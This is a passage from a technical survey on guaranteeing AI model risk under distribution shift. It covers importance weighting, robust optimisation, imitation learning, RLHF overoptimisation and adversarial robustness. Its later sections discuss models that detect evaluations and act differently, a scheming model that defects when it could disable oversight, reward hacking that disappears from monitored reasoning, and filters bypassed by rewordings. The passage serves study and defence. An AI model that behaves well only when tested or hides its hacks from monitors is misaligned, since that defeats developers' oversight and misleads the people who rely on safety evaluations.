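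The theorems don't prevent a method from working well in practice, and they don't apply once the developer has deployment labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a developer who grades a finished model on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from deployment can estimate its risk there to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, however much deployment differs from the old test.

### Importance weighting

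If the correct responses haven't changed and a developer knows how the inputs have, they can reuse the old test by multiplying the loss on each example by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of the example's probability in deployment to its probability in the test. Q(x) cancels, so the average over Q becomes the average over P.

In the hospital example, each medical question gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and every other prompt gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The weighted estimate is right on average, but 100 of the 10,000 examples now carry a fifth of the weight. The effective number of examples is

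(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (100 × 20² + 9,900 × 0.81²) ≈ 2,150.

If the tester fixed the numbers of medical and other prompts in advance and drew each group independently, Hoeffding's inequality holds with this figure in place of n. The margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.9. A new test with 2,000 medical prompts out of 10,000 would restore the original margin, so weighting makes most sense when new labels are expensive.

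Weighting works only if everything that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test, a condition that researchers often add to covariate shift, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note. If 5% of deployment prompts are in a language that the test left out, there are no examples of them to weight, so the estimate describes only the other 95%, and the weighted score does not reveal the gap. The weights are also hard to obtain for free text, because the probability of a prompt under either distribution is unknown and the developer has to estimate the ratio of the two.

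Even good weights can make the learned rule worse if the labels have changed too. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues again use cut-off rules, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version of their example, the source labels are 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again, and deployment uses only inputs above 0.9. Ordinary training picks the cut-off 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of the source data and on all of deployment. Weighting towards the region above 0.9 moves the cut-off to 1, which makes no errors there. But if the deployment labels above 0.9 are 0 instead, the learner has the same data and picks the same cut-offs, and in deployment the ordinary rule is always right and the weighted rule is always wrong.

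### Distributionally robust optimisation

A developer who doesn't know the deployment distribution can instead use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which means choosing a set of distributions around Q and training for the worst one. The guarantee covers every distribution in the set, and the size of the set is called its radius.

The assistant discussed earlier fails 2% of the time for English speakers and 18% for Welsh speakers, with equal numbers of each in the test. Suppose another candidate fails 11% and 12% of the time. The first candidate has the lower failure rate on the test mixture, 10% against 11.5%. If all the users could be Welsh speakers, the second has the lower worst-case rate, 12% against 18%. Their failure rates are equal when Welsh speakers make up 60% of users, which is a total variation distance of 0.1 from the test mixture. A developer who minimizes the worst-case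 failure rate within some radius of the test mixture therefore picks the first candidate if the radius is below 0.1. Above 0.1, the developer picks the second and accepts 1.5 points more error on the test mixture. The developer can't work out the right radius from the test data, and neither choice protects French speakers, who weren't in the test.

Including every distribution within a given distance doesn't solve the problem either. With pass/fail losses, the worst-case risk within total variation distance r is the certified risk plus r, capped at 1, for any model that can fail at all, so it ranks these models exactly as ordinary testing does. Robust optimisation changes which model is chosen only when the developer adds knowledge about which shifts are plausible, as with the two groups of speakers.

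### When the model can tell a test from real use

A capable language model may be able to recognise that it is being tested rather than deployed, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. If it can tell the two apart accurately enough, the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is large, so the total variation bound guarantees very little.

Let a be a model's *balanced accuracy* at telling test prompts from deployment prompts, which is the average of its success rates on the two kinds. Guessing scores 50%. Let A be the set of prompts that the model classifies as tests. It is right on a share Q(A) of the test prompts and 1 − P(A) of the deployment prompts. Since a is the average of these shares, Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1. This is a difference in the probability of one event under the two distributions, so the total variation distance between them is at least 2a −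 1. At 80% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.6, and a certified error of 1% allows an error of 61% or more in deployment.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript's origin. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a more test-like score than a random deployment transcript, which would be 0.5 by chance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that detection improves with model size, following a power law.

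An AUROC, like a balanced accuracy, implies a minimum total variation distance. If the distance is t, the share of evaluation transcripts above any cut-off score exceeds the share of deployment transcripts by at most t, which limits the AUROC to 1 − (1 − t)²/2. Leaving sampling error aside, an AUROC of 0.76 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 requires at least 0.53. If the error certified on these evaluations were 1%, the upper bound on the error for these deployment transcripts would be at least 32% or 54%, respectively.

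Some of that distance probably comes from subject matter. The evaluation transcripts lean towards short questions and answers, while the deployment transcripts lean towards coding sessions and come from public collections that may not resemble any company's real traffic. The test also uses a direct question, so it measures whether a model can tell evaluation from deployment when asked, not whether it would wonder unprompted. It also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

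Developers often monitor how frequently a model states that it is being tested, which is easier to measure. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does this significantly more than its predecessors did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the Beam model's rate is similar in safety tests and deployment traffic, except on tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). It adds that the absence of such statements is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

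*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports that warning. The study looked for a direction in the internal activations of six open models that separates benchmark prompts from real users' prompts, and found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Across prompts, the internal signal's correlation with stated awareness was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted stated awareness just as well. Training a model to stop mentioning tests could therefore make it mention them less often without changing what it detects.

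The obvious response is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives evaluation awareness as one reason to replay real conversations. But replays can carry traces of the model that first produced them. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with text from the model under test, and conversations that had begun with a Claude model still looked more like deployment than those that had begun with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family.

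Even if the prompts are identical, a model might still be able to tell training from deployment. On LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues describe language models that could detect and locate disturbances in their own activations, often perfectly. Given examples, the models also learned to tell random noise from dropout, which switches off parts of a network during training. They suggest that a model could infer from such disturbances that it is in training, whatever the data look like.

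### Does detection change behaviour?

A model that can distinguish two settings may still behave the same way in both. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property *evaluation invariance*. A model with perfect awareness and perfect invariance would have the same risk in both settings, provided it handled the two sets of prompts equally well in other respects.

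A simple formula separates the two quantities. Suppose a model fails at rate f₁ when it takes a prompt for a test and at rate f₂ when it takes it for real use, and nothing else affects its failures. Then

R_P − R_Q = (2a − 1)(f₂ − f₁).

The total variation bound assumes the worst-case value of the second factor, so measuring that factor could recover much of the guarantee. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes such a measurement, the "safety validity gap", which is the difference in a safety score between two contexts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test.

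This gap appears to vary by model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If the rates without the line held for prompts a model takes as real, and the rates with it for prompts a model takes as tests, then at a = 0.8 the formula would add 16 points to the measured risk of Fable 5.2 and 2.4 points to that of Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

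Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in a larger comparison of how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks at OpenAI. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong objective. These evaluations were inaccurate, but they underestimated how well the models did in production, which is a safer error than overestimating it.

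Some researchers alter the model instead of the prompt, suppressing internal features associated with recognising a test and then repeating the test. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing some of these features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced stated awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. According to the system-card passages that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the effect in that model was modest and mostly limited to misuse and harmful instructions from the developer's side. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests, or that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

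Anthropic's more recent figures don't establish the size of the gap. Cheema reports that internal readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the system card contains little about how those choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse. The audit is too optimistic if a model behaves more cautiously because it suspects a test, and too pessimistic if the model takes risks because it thinks nothing is real.

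A model's behavior can differ greatly between evaluation and deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that Hua and colleagues deliberately trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. Ordinary training was enough to produce this difference, but whether it produces dangerous differences that no one intended is disputed.

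### The opportunity to defect

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued that it is very hard to remove one difference between testing and deployment, which is that an attempt to steal money or disable oversight could succeed in deployment, while testers make sure it achieves nothing in a test. Suppose a model has goals that its developers would reject, and behaves well only while misbehaviour wouldn't advance those goals. If it can detect this difference, it has a reason to behave well in every test and to defect (act on its own goals against its developers) when it has a real opportunity.

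Making the test i.i.d. with deployment would solve the problem in theory, but the test would then have to include situations in which defection really succeeds and causes harm. If the testers block the harm, the test again differs from deployment. Grading a random sample of logged real use does give an i.i.d. test of past deployment, but the grading happens after the model has acted. Hubinger adds that updating the model after every step doesn't help, because later corrections can't, by definition, undo a catastrophe.

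The repairs above don't work in this case. Importance weighting needs examples of real opportunities, and the test has none. Robust optimisation can include them only if the developer can compute what the model would do when it had a real opportunity. The distance between the test and deployment distributions may also be tiny. If one prompt in a million offers a real opportunity, and every other prompt matches the test, the total variation distance is one in a million and the bound on the average loss barely changes. At a million prompts a day, that is still about one opportunity a day. The bound is correct, but it applies to an average of losses capped at 1, which is the wrong measure of the harm a single action can cause.

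The reply from invariance applies here too. Hubinger's argument shows that a model with bad goals could pass every test, not that training produces such models. A model with no wish to defect would behave the same when given a real opportunity. Evidence that a model's behaviour stays constant across contexts that seem more or less real makes it more likely that the model has no such wish. Hsu and Arnesen provide some evidence of this kind, since they found that merely announcing an evaluation had no significant effect. I.i.d. statistics can't turn this evidence into a guarantee, because every such experiment covers situations in which defection would fail or do little damage. Extending the results to other situations requires an explanation of why the model behaves well.

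Dropping the i.i.d. assumption from the mathematics doesn't by itself close this gap. *Distributional Shifts*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, points out that some prediction methods don't need the assumption and involve no literal "shift". A malicious predictor could still imitate a harmless one until a mistake would have consequences, and then give its first wrong answer.

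## Policies that produce their own inputs

Even a model without a tendency to defect can leave the distribution it was certified on, because its actions affect its later inputs. A coding agent that edits the wrong file has to continue from the edited file, and a language model that writes a false sentence has to continue from that sentence. The people who collected the training data didn't choose these situations, and a different policy would have led to different ones.

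### How errors compound

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct label. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, each episode has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the states in the expert's episodes, averaged over the T steps. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that the policy's expected cost is at most T²ε higher than the expert's. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem, and an inequality from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) leads to a short proof.

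1. Start the policy and the expert in the same state and expose them to the same random events. Until the policy's first error, both visit the same states.
2. The policy's error rates at the T steps add up to Tε. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error in an episode is at most Tε.
3. After the first error, the policy may be in states that the expert never visits, where ε tells us nothing. The extra cost is at most T, so its expected value is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

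This is the total variation bound applied to whole episodes, whose costs range up to T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 failed steps, which is the whole episode. A policy can reach this bound if it always errs at the first step, that error is irreversible, and it never errs in any later state that the expert visits. Its error rate on the expert's states is exactly 1%, but it can fail at all 100 steps. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, 63% of episodes contain at least one. If every step from the first error on fails, the policy fails at about 37 steps on average. Kääriäinen's 2006 example, which Ross and colleagues cite, is milder because a second error can cancel the first, but the policy still gets about 29 of 100 predictions wrong. A tester who scored any of these policies on 100 states from the expert's episodes would find one error on average.

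Language models have the same problem, called *exposure bias*. In training they predict each word from text that someone else wrote, but in use they predict it from their own output. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a quadratic worst case for a student model trained on a teacher model's reasoning. It states the result for the total variation distance between the two models' texts, but that distance is at most Lε over L steps. The worst case is quadratic only for the number of steps that go wrong.

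### Labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects labels where the learner goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy, and ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reached.
3. Add these labelled states to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

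The benefit comes from measuring ε on the policy's own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of an episode if the expert takes over right after it. Suppose the policy acts for the first t steps of one episode and the first t − 1 steps of another, and the expert acts for the rest of each. The episodes differ only in who acts at step t, in a state the policy reached, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the policy's error rate at that step. Adding these differences over all T steps shows that the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

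With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 3, the bound is 3 instead of 100. The factor u is small when the expert can recover from a mistake, as when a driver steers a drifting car back into its lane. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, even the expert may be unable to recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

DAgger needs roughly T rounds to find a policy whose error on the states it visits is within order 1/T of a benchmark, assuming unlimited episodes per round. With only a few episodes per round, the basic analysis requires order T² rounds. The benchmark is the error of the best single candidate policy on the states from all the rounds, so the guarantee is weak if no candidate can handle the states that early policies reached. In a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods. But DAgger requires an expert who can label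 unfamiliar states, and developers have to run flawed policies to find those states, which may be unacceptable if errors do real harm.

Developers of language models can often replace the human expert with another source of labels. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies targets for the next word at each point the student reaches. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to systems that search for passages one at a time and add each result to the query. A wrong passage stays in the query for every later search, but the known set of correct passages supplies a label for every state without extra labeling work.

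A tester can also run a finished policy for many independent episodes and mark each one as a pass or a failure, which is an ordinary i.i.d. test. The T²ε bound is needed only when the policy is tested on the expert's states.

### When the loss is quadratic

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how much a policy loses when it learns from n recorded episodes, and found that behaviour cloning often does much better than the old bound suggests. They studied training with the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. This is also the standard loss for training language models on text. If Π is the set of candidate policies and R is the range of an episode's total payoff, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's expected payoff falls short of the expert's by at most

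8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For 2⁸⁰ candidates, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 4.7% of R. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most 4.7 in an episode of 100 steps and 47 in one of 1,000, so the maximum loss grows linearly with the episode length T.

The log losses at each step add up to the log loss for the whole episode, so minimizing log loss fits the distribution of whole episodes. The proof can therefore bound the chance of any error in an episode directly, instead of bounding the error per step and multiplying by the number of steps, T.

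The result assumes that the expert is one of the candidates, that its actions aren't random, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each step, ln |Π| grows with T, so the loss can be quadratic in T. The loss can also be quadratic if no candidate matches the expert. For example, if the best candidate errs on 1% of the expert's states, more recordings can't remove that error, and the original worst case applies.

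An expert is harder to imitate if it doesn't always take the same action in the same state. Human writers are an example, since they don't always continue a sentence the same way. When each step has its own payoff, the learner may need order T² episodes to imitate such an expert, even if it has only two candidate policies to choose between and the expert labels the states the learner visits. Order T episodes are enough if no single action can change the expected payoff of the rest of the episode by more than a fixed amount.

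With payoffs scaled to a fixed range, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*. The loss did rise with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex expert. Every imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so these experiments don't show what happens when no candidate can match the expert.

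When a robot outputs continuous quantities such as steering angles, its learned policy is nearly always slightly off, so counting errors isn't enough. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss in this setting can grow exponentially with T, however easy the prediction problem is, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues intuitively that some dependence on T may be unavoidable, because fitting the expert's data guarantees the policy's accuracy only near the expert's trajectories.

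*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that errors can grow by a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps when a policy sees only the current state. For smooth, deterministic systems, predicting k actions at a time reduces this factor to about (k + 1)^(T/k). With T = 20 and k = 5, the factor falls from about a million to about 1,300. A policy that chooses each action from an earlier observation gets the same reduction, so the benefit comes from predicting from past states rather than from committing to several actions together.

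### Optimising a learned reward

Imitation can't teach an assistant to do better than its examples, so developers often add *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the standard procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the assistant is trained to get high scores. The prompts can stay i.i.d. throughout, but the compared answers come from earlier policies, and training moves the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those whose scores are too high.

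Suppose all the compared answers come from one *reference policy*. The reward model scores 999 in 1,000 of them correctly, but the other one is a bad answer that it scores higher than any good answer. The simplest way to optimise against this model is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. The returned answer is bad if any of the n draws is overrated, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. The reward model's error rate on reference answers is 0.1% whatever n is, and a test on 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of finding no errors.

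A more accurate reward model doesn't solve the problem in general. Let the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η be the average size of the reward model's error on answers drawn from the reference policy. However small η is, it doesn't by itself bound the trained policy's *regret*, the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy gives some worthless answers, with a true reward of 0, with total probability at most η. Such answers nearly always exist for long texts. If the reward model scores them 1 and scores everything else correctly, its average error is at most η. But if every other answer has a true reward below 1, the policy with the highest score gives only worthless answers.

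Regret can again be bounded if the reference policy *covers* the available policies, meaning that none of them makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. The reward model's average error under any available policy is then at most Cη, so it can overrate the trained policy and underrate the best one by at most Cη each. Since the trained policy has the highest score, its regret is at most 2Cη. With η = 0.001, this bound is 2% of the reward range for C = 10, but 100% for C = 500, which guarantees nothing. Best-of-1,000 sampling can raise C to almost 1,000.

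RLHF usually limits the change with a penalty: the policy maximises its expected score minus τ times its *KL divergence* from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and under the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so if scores are between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/τ). The trained policy must also score at least as high as the reference policy, because otherwise making no change would have been better. Its true reward is therefore at most (C + 1)η below the reference policy's.

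At τ = 0.5 and η = 0.001, this limits the harm to 0.8% of the reward range, but at τ = 0.1 the bound is useless. The trained policy's behaviour is just as sensitive to τ. If 1 in 1,000 answers is overrated and scores 1, while the rest score 0.5, the trained policy gives overrated answers 0.3% of the time at τ = 0.5, 13% at τ = 0.1 and 96% at τ = 0.05. The KL divergence can also look small when the behaviour has changed a lot. A policy that always gives overrated answers can have a divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9, which is about 0.01 per word for a 700-word answer.

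The penalty protects what the reference policy already does well, but a strong penalty also prevents large improvements. A developer who wants them can collect new comparisons on the trained policy's answers and refit the reward model, as in DAgger, though this corrects only errors that human raters can recognise.

These precautions are unnecessary if the reward is right about every possible answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a sound proof checker that rewards proofs of a precisely stated theorem. A software test suite is a weaker reward, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. They add that this can happen without the model intending to deceive.

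### Monitors and training pressure

Developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The monitor's miss rate holds for the policy that produced the test data, and further training can change that policy. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes such a change in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized *reward hacking* (earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) in the model's written reasoning.

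According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, a monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a fall of about 10%, while the number it missed roughly quadrupled.

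This change can happen without any intention to hide. Training can reduce such a penalty by removing either the shortcut or the words that reveal it. If the shortcut still earns reward, removing only the words avoids the penalty and keeps that reward. The estimate would still be wrong if one adjusted the monitor's old error rates for a new number of hacks, as one would for label shift, because the reasoning that accompanies a hack has also changed.

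Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. But this is one comparison between small runs, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

Keeping the monitor out of the training reward removes the direct pressure to hack silently, but developers can still select for silent hacking when they choose between models. Suppose that 45 of 100 candidate models don't hack, 50 hack openly and 5 hack silently. Rejecting every model that the monitor flags reduces the share that hack from 55% to 10%, but the remaining hackers are all silent, so the monitor misses all of them. To measure how often the chosen model hacks, developers need a check that they didn't use to choose it and that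 doesn't rely on its reasoning, such as expert inspection of a random sample of its solutions.

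## Adversarial inputs and the option to abstain

Training can accidentally produce behavior that falls in a monitor's blind spots, and attackers look for those blind spots deliberately. Attackers don't draw their prompts from the certified distribution, so a low average failure rate on that distribution doesn't limit how often they succeed. Some guarantees hold no matter which change from a stated set an attacker makes to each prompt. Others hold for arbitrary inputs, but only because the model may decline to answer.

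### Robust risk

Let U(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker could substitute for x, such as rewordings of a prompt. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define the *robust risk* of a model h as its expected worst loss over these sets:

robust risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over z in U(x) of ℓ(h(z), y) ].

The expectation is over clean examples (x, y) from D. Ordinary risk is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

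Robust risk can be 1 even when risk is 0. Suppose D consists of 1,000 equally likely harmful requests, all of which a filter should block. Each request has 50 versions, the original and 49 rewordings, and no two requests share a version. The filter blocks every original but lets through one rewording of each. Its risk is 0 because D contains only originals, and its robust risk is 1 because every request has a version that gets through. An attacker who picks one version at random succeeds 2% of the time, while one who tries all 50 always succeeds.

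The worst loss over U(x) is still a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 10,000 i.i.d. clean prompts, a tester can estimate a fixed model's robust risk to within 1.4 percentage points, provided they can find the worst version of each prompt. They can try every version if there are only 50, but with free text they can only search, and they may miss the worst one. The test then gives a lower estimate of the robust risk, but a safety argument needs an upper one.

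### Learning a robust model

*Robust PAC learning* requires that, for every D, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust risk be within ε of the best candidate's. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any choice of the sets U(x), but some classes require an *improper* learner, which may return a predictor from outside the class.

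A smaller version of their construction shows why. There are 300 harmful requests. Every candidate filter blocks all the originals but misses one rewording of exactly 100 requests. The class has one candidate for each choice of 100 requests, and no two candidates miss the same rewording. Only 200 of the requests occur in deployment, so the candidate that misses rewordings of only the other 100 is perfectly robust. The learner sees 100 examples and can avoid candidates that miss rewordings of those, but any candidate it then picks misses a rewording of 100 requests it hasn't seen. At least half of the unseen requests occur in deployment. If the 200 deployment requests were picked at random, the learner's robust risk would average at least 25%. The full theorem combines such constructions for all sample sizes into one class with a VC dimension of at most 1, so no amount of data is enough for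 a learner that has to stay inside the class.

In this example, the rule "block everything" is perfectly robust, but it isn't in the class. The general method trains many candidates on small parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. The parts are chosen so that the vote is right on every version of every training example. The sample size needed is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, though for linear rules it grows roughly with the square of that dimension.

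The theorem still assumes that the clean inputs are i.i.d. and that the learner knows U. Neither assumption fits free text. An attacker doesn't have to start from a prompt that an ordinary user would send, and nobody can list all the rewordings, translations and fictional framings that preserve a request's meaning. A list that is too short misses attacks, while one that is too long includes prompts with a different correct answer, so that no model can have a low robust risk. Images raise the same problem. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites spammers who got explicit pictures past detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle, while most robustness research studied changes too small to see. Even without an attacker, the i.i.d. assumption fits web-scale training text poorly, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Black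 Box*.

### Attackers who adapt

A certificate for a fixed collection of attacks, such as the Egida certificates for safety judges, bounds the failure rate on that mix. Suppose the bound is 1% and an attacker tries attacks from the same mix. If 1% of them work, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average to find one that does, and can then reuse it with a 100% success rate. The certificate is still correct for the original mix, but this attacker no longer uses that mix.

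Testers can search for such inputs before release, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs the testers never considered, or search with more resources than the testers had. Attackers who adapt to a defence have often beaten it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they examined.

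### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

A *selective classifier* answers some inputs and declines the rest. It can avoid all errors by declining everything, so a useful guarantee has to limit refusals as well. Goldwasser and colleagues measure the two on different distributions:

- The *error rate* is the probability that an input from deployment gets an answer and the answer is wrong.
- The *rejection rate* is the probability that the classifier declines an input from the training distribution.

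A *PQ learner* is one that keeps both below any chosen ε, whatever the two distributions are. In the name, P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution, the reverse of the notation above. No learner can guarantee a low rejection rate in deployment, because deployment may have nothing in common with training. But the rejection rate in deployment is at most the rejection rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

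The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all inputs, including those the classifier declined. A classifier with a 3% error rate that declines 95% of deployment inputs could be wrong on 60% of those it answers.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples.
2. Look for a candidate that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs that h would still answer. "Many" means more than a share ε of all the deployment inputs.
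3. Decline every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when there is no such candidate.

The proof assumes that the correct rule is one of the candidates. The correct rule agrees with h on the training examples, so when the search stops, the two can disagree on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, and these disagreements are h's errors. Each round declines more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and no round declines a training example. A bound based on the VC dimension then shows that new inputs from the training distribution are rarely declined.

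Abstaining offers a way around the earlier impossibility result, in which all training inputs were odd-numbered points and all deployment inputs were even-numbered. Suppose one candidate labels every point 0 and another labels only the even points 1. They agree on the training data but disagree on every even point, so Rejectron abstains on all deployment inputs. This avoids errors but makes it useless in deployment.

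For a class of VC dimension d, with n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, let

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate is at most ε*. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, these limits are 57% and 29%, which are too high to guarantee much. For n = 1,000,000, they are 6.8% and 3.4%. A better algorithm couldn't improve much on this in general, because some classes need on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, compared with roughly d/ε when there is no shift. Like the Ben-David bound, the formula gives no usable limit for a large language model.

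A second theorem covers an attacker who sees h and the training data and can replace any number of inputs in a test batch. The learner sees the whole batch before it decides which inputs to decline. With the same d and δ and a million examples of each kind, it errs on at most 2.0% of the batch, and false alarms (refusals of inputs the attacker left alone) make up at most another 2.0%. Seeing the batch is essential because an attacker can repeat one successful input thousands of times. The learner can detect the resulting cluster, but if it had fixed its refusals in advance, it would keep getting that input wrong. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm declined mostly such repeated errors. When the training data were all lower-case, it declined mostly capitals.

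The guarantees weaken if no candidate is always right. If the best one errs at rate η on both distributions, no learner can in general keep the combined rate of errors and rejections below order √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%, ignoring constants. The error bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) rises as the developer tolerates fewer rejections. If the same candidate is best on both distributions and errs on 0.5% of each, the bound is about 10.5% when the developer tolerates a 10% rejection rate, and above 100% when they tolerate only 1%.

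### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the candidate with the fewest errors on any labelled data, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this subroutine with a weaker one that only has to handle label noise in one direction, and proves that nothing weaker is enough. Even the weaker subroutine looks computationally hard for rules as simple as "flag the request if features A, B and C are all present", because an efficient PQ learner for such rules would also yield an efficient PAC learner for rules that combine many of them with "or". Whether such a PAC learner exists is a long-standing open problem.

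Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the learner decline only the whole deployment population. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- *Soundness:* if it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
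- *Completeness:* if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, it accepts.

One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to k input features. The learner rejects if the moments of the deployment inputs differ from those of the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. This works when the correct rule lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on the training distribution. The average squared gap between these two polynomials depends only on moments, so it stays small in deployment if the moments match.

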